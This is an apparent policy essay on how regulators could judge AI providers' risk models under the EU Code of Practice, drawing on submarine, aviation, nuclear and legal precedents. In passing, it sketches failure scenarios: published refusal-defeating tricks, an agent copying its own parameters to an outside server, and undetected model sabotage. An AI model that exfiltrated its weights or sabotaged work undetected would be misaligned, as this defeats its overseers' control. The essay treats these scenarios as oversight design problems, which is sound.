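SUBSAFE covers only whether the hull stays watertight and whether the submarine can recover from flooding. For each requirement, engineers must produce "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, such as the origin of a piece of steel or the hull's strength at a given depth. The Navy will not certify work without that evidence, even if the work is done well. It does not accept probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify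 them. It also separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that people can check each independently.

Critics of numerical risk estimates can point to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as proof that a strict safety regime doesn't need them. Touzet and colleagues reply that submarine engineers do use probabilities for new technology, and cite a study of fires in lithium-ion batteries. But that study covered conventional submarines, and the US Navy's are all nuclear-powered, so it provides little evidence about SUBSAFE.

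SUBSAFE depends on knowing how steel behaves. Once a hull has withstood the pressure at a certain depth, engineers can calculate what it will withstand on the next dive, but nobody can calculate whether an AI model that has refused 1,000 harmful requests will refuse one worded differently. SUBSAFE also has its own failure record, since the Navy has not lost a certified submarine. A new AI regime would have no such record to show that its kind of evidence was enough.

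The approach could still work for the safeguards around a model. A regulator could require a provider to produce evidence of which model version a filter covers, whether the filter was on during the tests, who repeated the tests, and whether the stored parameters are encrypted. A provider that claimed to have "robust safeguards" but couldn't produce this evidence would fail, and an inspector could establish that without any accident records. The evidence would not, however, show that the risk is low.

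### Severe scenarios and single safeguards

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs deterministic rules as well as probabilities, because some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Providers should have to prove that these harms can't happen, they say, but providers can't prove this for current AI models, for three reasons. The models can do so many things that nobody can write a complete and stable list of credible accidents. The models can also find ways around rules, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. And nobody can directly test for a catastrophe such as loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems that engineers could verify as safe. The Code mentions techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but only as one example of a safeguard.

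Zero is a stricter standard than any of the three industries applies. Even the FAA accepts catastrophic failure conditions at about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Touzet and colleagues also count banks' stress tests as deterministic, though these tests don't prove that a bank can't fail. Supervisors choose a severe recession or market crash and check whether the bank would survive it.

An AI regulator could write a similar list of scenarios. Since nobody can predict what the model will do, each scenario should start after the model or a safeguard has failed, and be used to check which safeguards still work.

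| Assume that | Check whether |
| --- | --- |
| Someone publishes a trick that defeats the model's refusals | Output filters and account monitoring still stop the attack |
| The output filter stops working | The provider notices and cuts off access in time |
| An agent tries to copy the model's parameters to an outside server | Network controls block the transfer |
| Thieves have obtained the parameters | Any safeguard remains |

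Engineers can answer most of these questions by examining ordinary software and procedures, without proof about the model itself. Medical device makers similarly assume that their software has failed and look for protection outside it. The list would also need fixed pass marks, such as how many minutes the provider has to cut off access. Someone other than the provider should choose the scenarios, because the provider could leave out the ones it would fail.

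In the last scenario, thieves who have the parameters can remove the safeguards, so any model capable of catastrophic harm would fail. Reactor regulators avoid such results by listing only "credible" accidents, but deciding whether a theft is credible means judging its probability, even if nobody has to calculate it. A fixed list also doesn't help much with manipulation, where the harm may be spread over many conversations that each look harmless.

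For AI, aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures could become a rule that the failure of any one safeguard must not allow a catastrophe. A provider with refusal training, an output filter and account monitoring would switch off each in turn and have testers attack the system with the other two in place. If the testers succeeded with the filter off, the provider would be relying on the filter alone and would have to add protection.

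The result can't prove that the design is safe. If testers fail in all 1,000 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and real attackers may be more skilled. But a single success shows that the design breaks the rule, so the rule would constrain a provider with no failure record.

The deterministic rule would also greatly affect companies that publish their models' parameters. Nobody could publish a model capable of catastrophic harm, because users could remove every safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor give restrictions on open release as an example of a policy that a government has to justify to the people it disadvantages. The regulator would still have to explain why it considered the catastrophe credible, so the rule wouldn't end the dispute over evidence.

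### What an AI failure record would need

Even Koessler and colleagues, who want numerical limits, say companies and regulators should first gather data on near misses and small-scale harm. The Code already requires some of this data collection. A provider must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, for example to health or property. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and complete it within 60 days of resolving the incident.

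The final report has to include the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that contributed, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An analyst could use it to correct the pathways in a risk model, but not to calculate a frequency.

| What a failure record needs | What the Code requires | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete counts of failures | Reports of serious incidents, and a search of sources such as police reports, news and incident databases | Harm that nobody traces to the AI model |
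| Counted exposures | A description of how people use the model | The number of uses in the same period |
| Near misses | Data on near misses linked to a serious incident, and an updated Model Report if they undermine the case for release | A clear threshold, and a separate report when no serious incident follows |
| Comparable versions | The name of the model involved | A rule for when to combine the records of different versions |

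Comparing incident counts without exposure data can rank providers in the wrong order. Suppose one provider reports 3 serious incidents and another reports 12, but the first provider's agents carried out 10 million tasks and the second's carried out 200 million. The second provider has four times as many incidents but one fifth of the rate, at 0.06 per million tasks compared with 0.3. Providers that run their own models could count tasks from their logs. The unit of exposure would have to suit the risk. For example, misuse could be measured per attempt to bypass a safeguard, and the risk that an agent might act without permission could be measured per hour of internet access. For models whose parameters anyone can download, nobody knows the number of uses.

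The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Under that definition, one provider might count every request for a nerve agent recipe that its filter blocked, while another might count only attacks that got past every safeguard and failed by luck. The NRC uses a threshold of a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, which it can estimate because it has a risk model of every plant. An AI regulator could use a simpler threshold, such as any event in which at least two safeguards failed.

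Short product lives are harder to deal with. To show that serious incidents occur in fewer than one in a million uses, a provider needs about 3 million uses without a serious incident. If it replaces the model after a million uses, each version's record can show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. Combining the records of three versions would reach the target, but only if the versions are similar enough to treat as one model.

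The Code has a test that could help decide when to combine models' records, though the Code uses it to reduce providers' duties. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it creates no materially different scenario, scores at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. Small updates might pass, but a new flagship model would usually fail because providers build it to be more capable. The record would then start again from zero just when the risk is most uncertain.

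A long record of small harms also wouldn't show how often catastrophes happen. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths for a good trend, and any estimate would probably be very low and apply only to today's technology.

The record would be more useful for checking the individual steps of a risk model. In the earlier example, the provider expected 8% of attacks with AI help to succeed. If investigators later found 200 such attacks, of which 30 had succeeded, the rate would be 15%. If the provider's figure were right and the attacks were independent, 30 or more successes would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The provider would have to revise its estimate unless investigators had missed most of the failed attacks.

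## Judging whether an AI risk model is state of the art

If the AI Office fines a provider because its risk model falls short of Measure 3.3, the provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The AI Office and the court would both have to decide what "state of the art" means for a particular method. The EU Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, at the forefront of research, while ISO 14971 ties it to generally accepted good practice. These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method.

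### One method under two definitions

SaferAI's method for modelling cyber misuse ties experts' estimates to benchmark scores. It may well be state of the art under the Code's definition, since it comes from current research and goes further than a capability score, but it doesn't meet ISO 14971's definition because it is too new to be generally accepted in the field.

A short memo that rates the risk "moderate" would count as state of the art if every large provider accepted it as the best way to assess the risk.

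If all the providers later switched to SaferAI's method, it would become state of the art in ISO's sense, even though its quality would not have changed. Under a literal reading of the Code, it would stop being state of the art at the same time, because it would no longer be ahead of accepted practice.

The European Commission has used both kinds of definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request for European AI standards, which defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability "accepted as good practice in technology". Under the request, this need not include research that is still experimental, so SaferAI's method would probably be excluded for now. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the wording of an earlier draft as so vague that it was circular, because it was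 unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it.

The difference could matter more later. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Code is only an interim measure until standards exist. If a future standard for general-purpose models used the definition in the Commission's request, a provider could comply by using a generally accepted method, so replacing the Code could lower the requirement for risk modelling.

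### How courts have graded technical standards

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in 1978, in a case about the licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It distinguished three phrases in German law:

- "Generally recognised rules of technology" require an authority only to find out what most practitioners accept.
- "State of technology" requires it to look at the forefront of technical development, even if most practitioners haven't followed yet, and so to take sides when experts disagree.
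- "State of science and technology", the phrase in German nuclear law, requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge calls for. If engineers can't yet provide them, the plant gets no licence.

In a 1997 product liability case, the Court of Justice interpreted a related phrase, "the state of scientific and technical knowledge". A producer can escape liability for a defect that no one could have discovered given that knowledge. The court held that the phrase means the most advanced knowledge, whatever the usual practice in the industry, but that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale.

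ISO 14971's definition of state of the art is close to the German "generally recognised rules". The Code's "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" could correspond to either of the stricter German phrases, "state of technology" or "state of science and technology". For loss of human control, where every existing method is weak, the choice between them would decide whether a provider could comply at all. A provider would have to use the best method available under "state of technology", but might have to wait until someone invented an adequate one under "state of science and technology".

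"State of technology" seems the better reading, because Measure 3.3 requires providers to use methods, and they can't use one that doesn't exist. A weak method would still count against a provider under Measure 4.1, which requires the provider's safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment. A provider with a poor risk model should therefore need a larger margin before it releases the AI model.

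### A proposal to let outside experts decide

Neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to settle competing claims about the state of the art, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a joint policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and the non-profit The Future Society. They argue that scholars, civil society and independent experts should establish the state of the art through scientific debate, and that provider practice alone can't determine it.

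The Future Society (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains how this fits the Code's wording. A method goes "beyond" best practice when its support comes from the wider expert community rather than from providers' acceptance. Anyone, including a provider, may propose a method, but the claims for it must hold up, for instance under peer review or independent reproduction. On this reading, a method that every provider uses could remain state of the art if outside experts had validated it and knew of nothing better.

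The memo proposes three criteria, which it bases on precedents in EU law. The table applies them to SaferAI's method.

| Criterion | What it requires | SaferAI's cyber method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Providers can technically adopt the method | Passes, since SaferAI has published it and it relies on two existing benchmarks |
| Proportionality | The best trade-off between effectiveness and burden, with more burden justified where risks are high or uncertain | Unknown, because nobody has measured its effectiveness |
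| Verifiability | Outsiders can check the claims, and tests give reproducible results | Partly passes, since the experts recorded their reasons, but the main check used simulated experts and gave very different totals |

The availability criterion puts the memo's standard close to the German "state of technology", and it resembles the Court of Justice's condition that knowledge be accessible. A provider can meet the criterion through partial disclosure if publishing the whole method would be dangerous, as with a biological risk model that lists the hardest steps in making a pathogen.

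Proportionality is the hardest criterion to apply because an assessor can estimate what a method costs but cannot easily judge whether its benefit justifies that cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world remains limited.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Two teams could apply the same method to the same AI model to see how far their results differ. An organiser could plant errors in a risk model and count how many the reviewers find, as SaferAI did on a small scale. Researchers could compare predictions about frequent attack steps with later incidents. None of these tests would show that an estimate of catastrophic risk is correct, but it would be hard to call a method effective if it failed them.

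The memo also sets out a process. Someone monitors where existing risk management falls short, and anyone can then submit research that fills a gap. The AI Office assesses the submission, with help from the EU's Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art. To make this work, the memo recommends that the AI Office:

- issue guidance on how to assess claims, including how to judge effectiveness;
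- set up secure channels for submitting evidence;
- give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputed cases;
- regularly consult existing expert networks;
- keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

Some of the memo's 17 authors also develop methods that might end up in such a register. Anna Wisakanto led the work to adapt the reactor method for AI, and Henry Papadatos co-wrote SaferAI's general paper on risk modelling. This work means they know the subject well, but in a field this small, the same people will often invent methods and validate them. The process would need rules to stop anyone from assessing their own work.

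### How the proposal compares with the reactor procedure

US reactor regulation already has a procedure for newly developed methods, which answers some of the same questions differently.

| Question | Reactor methods in the US | The memo's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposes a method? | Mostly industry bodies and reactor owners | Anyone |
| Who reviews it? | Independent peer reviewers, in a scheme that the industry runs | The AI Office, with the Scientific Panel where necessary |
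| What must it meet? | Six high-level and 21 supporting requirements | Three criteria, with guidance to follow |
| What can others see? | EPRI's public register of methods and their review status, while the NRC gets a summary of the review | A register, partly restricted |
| What if reviewers find faults? | Owners can't use the method for licensing until someone closes the findings, unless the NRC judges it directly | None of the five recommendations covers this |
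| Who checks that a company applied it properly? | Reviewers, in a separate review | None of the five recommendations covers this |

The memo's process lets a wider range of people propose a method than the reactor procedure does. In the reactor procedure, academics and critics have no comparable way to propose one, and the companies that do often benefit if their method produces lower risk estimates.

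Separately checking how each company applies a method matters more than deciding who may propose one. In the benchmarking exercises on reactor operators' errors, teams that used the same method on the same task still got very different results. Because the register would show only that a method is sound, a provider could likewise pick SaferAI's method from it, choose nine experts who all expect little risk, and report a reassuringly low estimate.

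A register also needs deadlines for adopting new methods. EU law on industrial pollution offers a model. The European Commission publishes conclusions on the "best available techniques" for each industry, and authorities then have four years to bring existing plants' permits into line. Four years is far too long for AI, but a shorter fixed period would help. Without one, a provider that finished its risk model a week before the AI Office registered a better method wouldn't know whether it had to redo the model. The pollution law also has a category for emerging techniques, and a similar category in the register would suit a promising method that only one research group has tried.

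### Cost, reviewers and methods fixed too early

Providers may object to the effort required. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that parts of the draft were overly complex and would use up finite risk management resources without clear added value. By contrast, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he thought big companies could mostly comply with even that draft's most intensive requirements. Neither was commenting on the final text.

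SaferAI's experts each needed up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. If each of the Code's four specified risks had nine scenarios, with nine experts working on each scenario, a provider would need 324 of these part-time assignments. Ten providers working separately would need 3,240. If they shared one study, each would pay for about 32. Most of the work could be shared because it doesn't depend on whose AI model is under review. The rate of ransomware attacks without AI is the same for every provider, and estimates tied to a benchmark task apply to any model that can solve it. The Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods, and the case for sharing these estimates is even stronger.

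A lack of reviewers may be harder to fix. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the Scientific Panel, who also warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on classifying models. Under the Commission's rules, at least four fifths of the panel should come from the EU or from associated countries in the European Economic Area. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain, where much of the research on AI risk models takes place. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs have urged the EU to "dramatically increase" the AI Office's funding and staff, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

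Reviewing the risk models would take a fairly small staff. Suppose ten providers each release two AI models a year and model four risks for each, which makes 80 risk models. If two reviewers spend two weeks on each risk model, the work takes 320 person-weeks, or about seven people working full time. The AI Office could afford seven people, but it may have more difficulty finding seven who have built such risk models and have no ties to a provider.

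The most serious objection is that a register could lock in methods too early. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another position paper in the lobby register, asked for less prescriptive measures that focus more on outcomes. The field is young. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI as "very nascent", and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists risk analysis and prediction among its research topics. If the AI Office had registered SaferAI's method this year, providers might keep using it after AI models had solved every task in its benchmarks.

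Under one of the Code's recitals, a provider that can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art. But a company with a deadline will probably choose a method the regulator has already listed. It would be better for the register to concentrate on requirements that any method must meet, as the NRC's procedure does, and to list particular methods only as examples. A requirement to record each expert's reasons will still be useful when today's benchmarks are obsolete.

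### What providers publish

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies with the Code's third draft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures, but cautions that this doesn't indicate legal compliance. A passage can match a measure without showing how well the company carried it out.

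Public documents from three of the Code's signatories vary considerably in detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 are general policies, while Anthropic's sabotage risk report of October 2025 examines one model, Claude Opus 4.

| What to look for | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Anthropic's report |
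| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathways | Brief threat models behind the capability thresholds | Thresholds based on foreseeable paths to severe harm | A list of pathways, with an argument about each |
| Probabilities | None for the harms | None for the harms | In words: "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| Assumptions | Few | Few | Stated and discussed |
| Shared causes | No separate search | No separate search | No separate search |
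| Outside review | Where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Optional | By METR, a research organisation that published its review |

Anthropic's report is the closest of the three to a risk model in the Code's sense, and it shows why shared causes matter. Two general claims support its conclusion about most of the pathways: the model has no consistent dangerous goals, and it cannot carry out complex sabotage undetected. If either claim is wrong, several pathways become more dangerous at once. A reviewer would want to know how much the overall risk would then rise.

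All three documents predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so they don't show what the office now receives. More recent ratings don't establish whether a company's risk modelling is state of the art either. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives Anthropic the highest overall grade. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers. Those are good reasons to trust OpenAI's test results, but they don't show that it has traced the path from a test result to a harm. The index also gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Both xAI and Mistral have signed the Safety and Security chapter, so a signature alone is weak evidence of good practice.

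Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also distinguish problems where experts haven't reached a consensus from those where a company has failed to do what experts agree on. The AI Office could use the same distinction, since a provider can hardly be at fault for not solving a problem that nobody else has solved.

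### Missing publication and missing work

A company may have built a risk model even if outsiders can't find one on its website. Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a provider to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the provider may remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

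The AI Office could mistake work that was never done for work that a provider hadn't written up. Because the Code lets providers compile their reasons for choosing a method after the AI Office asks for them, a memo might describe thinking that nobody did before the release. A reviewer should therefore ask for records made during the work, such as dated drafts, each expert's original answers, and reviewers' objections, which are much harder to produce afterwards than a memo.

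The Code also gives reviewers a way to test a provider's forecasting. Under Measure 1.1, a provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Signatory Taskforce focused on such forecasts at its third meeting. These forecasts can be checked fairly soon, unlike estimates of a catastrophe. Suppose a provider gives ten date ranges, each with 80% confidence, and only four turn out to be right. If the stated confidence were accurate and the forecasts independent, four or fewer would be right only about 0.6% of the time. The reviewer would have good reason to doubt the provider's other probabilities.

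### Standards that exist or are under way

Several organisations have written or are drafting standards for AI risk management, but a reviewer may not be able to rely on them because most are meant for other kinds of AI.

| Document | What it covers | Does it apply to general-purpose models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management standard from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards (in draft as prEN 18228) | High-risk AI systems under the AI Act, such as software that screens job applicants | Not to the duties in Article 55 |
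| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing risks from AI | Yes in principle, but it mainly addresses narrow AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work, with certification available | Yes in principle, but it mainly addresses narrow AI |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency (2023), with a profile for generative AI (2024) | Voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI | Yes, especially the profile |

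Ziosi and colleagues judge that the two ISO/IEC documents mainly address narrow AI. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show that a provider has procedures for managing AI, but not that its cyber risk model meets Measure 3.3.

The gap has led researchers to write their own adaptations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 into guidance for developers of large models. It recommends that developers track important risks they can't yet measure, look for correlated failures across high-stakes uses, and record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Developers can follow these recommendations without failure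 records, and a reviewer can check each one. But the profile is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how to build a risk model of a particular attack.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* reports on a meeting where experts from government, industry, universities and civil society began work on a common standard for capability tiers. It says that a complete standard will need further work.

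### A checklist for reviewers

Until the AI Office issues guidance, a reviewer could start with the following list, which applies to any method. Passing doesn't show that a provider's risk is low, but a provider that fails several items would struggle to call its risk model state of the art under either definition.

| Item | Document to ask for | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of method | A dated comparison with other methods, including published research | The provider compared itself only with competitors, or wrote the comparison after the request |
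| Search for hazards | The full list, with reasons for each hazard left out | The list contains only the Code's four specified risks |
| Pathways | A diagram or memo for each scenario | The account jumps from a benchmark score to a harm |
| Probabilities | A table with the source, range and time period of each estimate | A percentage has no period, or an uncertain input has no range |
| Expert judgement | Each expert's answers and reasons | Only the average survives, or all the "experts" are copies of one AI model |
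| Shared causes | Results of attacks on all the safeguards together | The provider tested each safeguard alone and multiplied the results |
| Assumptions | A study that varies them singly and in combination | A plausible change would reverse the release decision, and the provider didn't mention it |
| Outside review | The reviewers' findings and the provider's replies | Outsiders tested the AI model but never saw the risk model |
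| Use in the decision | Minutes or a memo from the release decision | The provider finished the risk model after deciding to release |
| Updates | A changelog for the risk model | The AI model gained new tools or abilities, but the risk model stayed the same |
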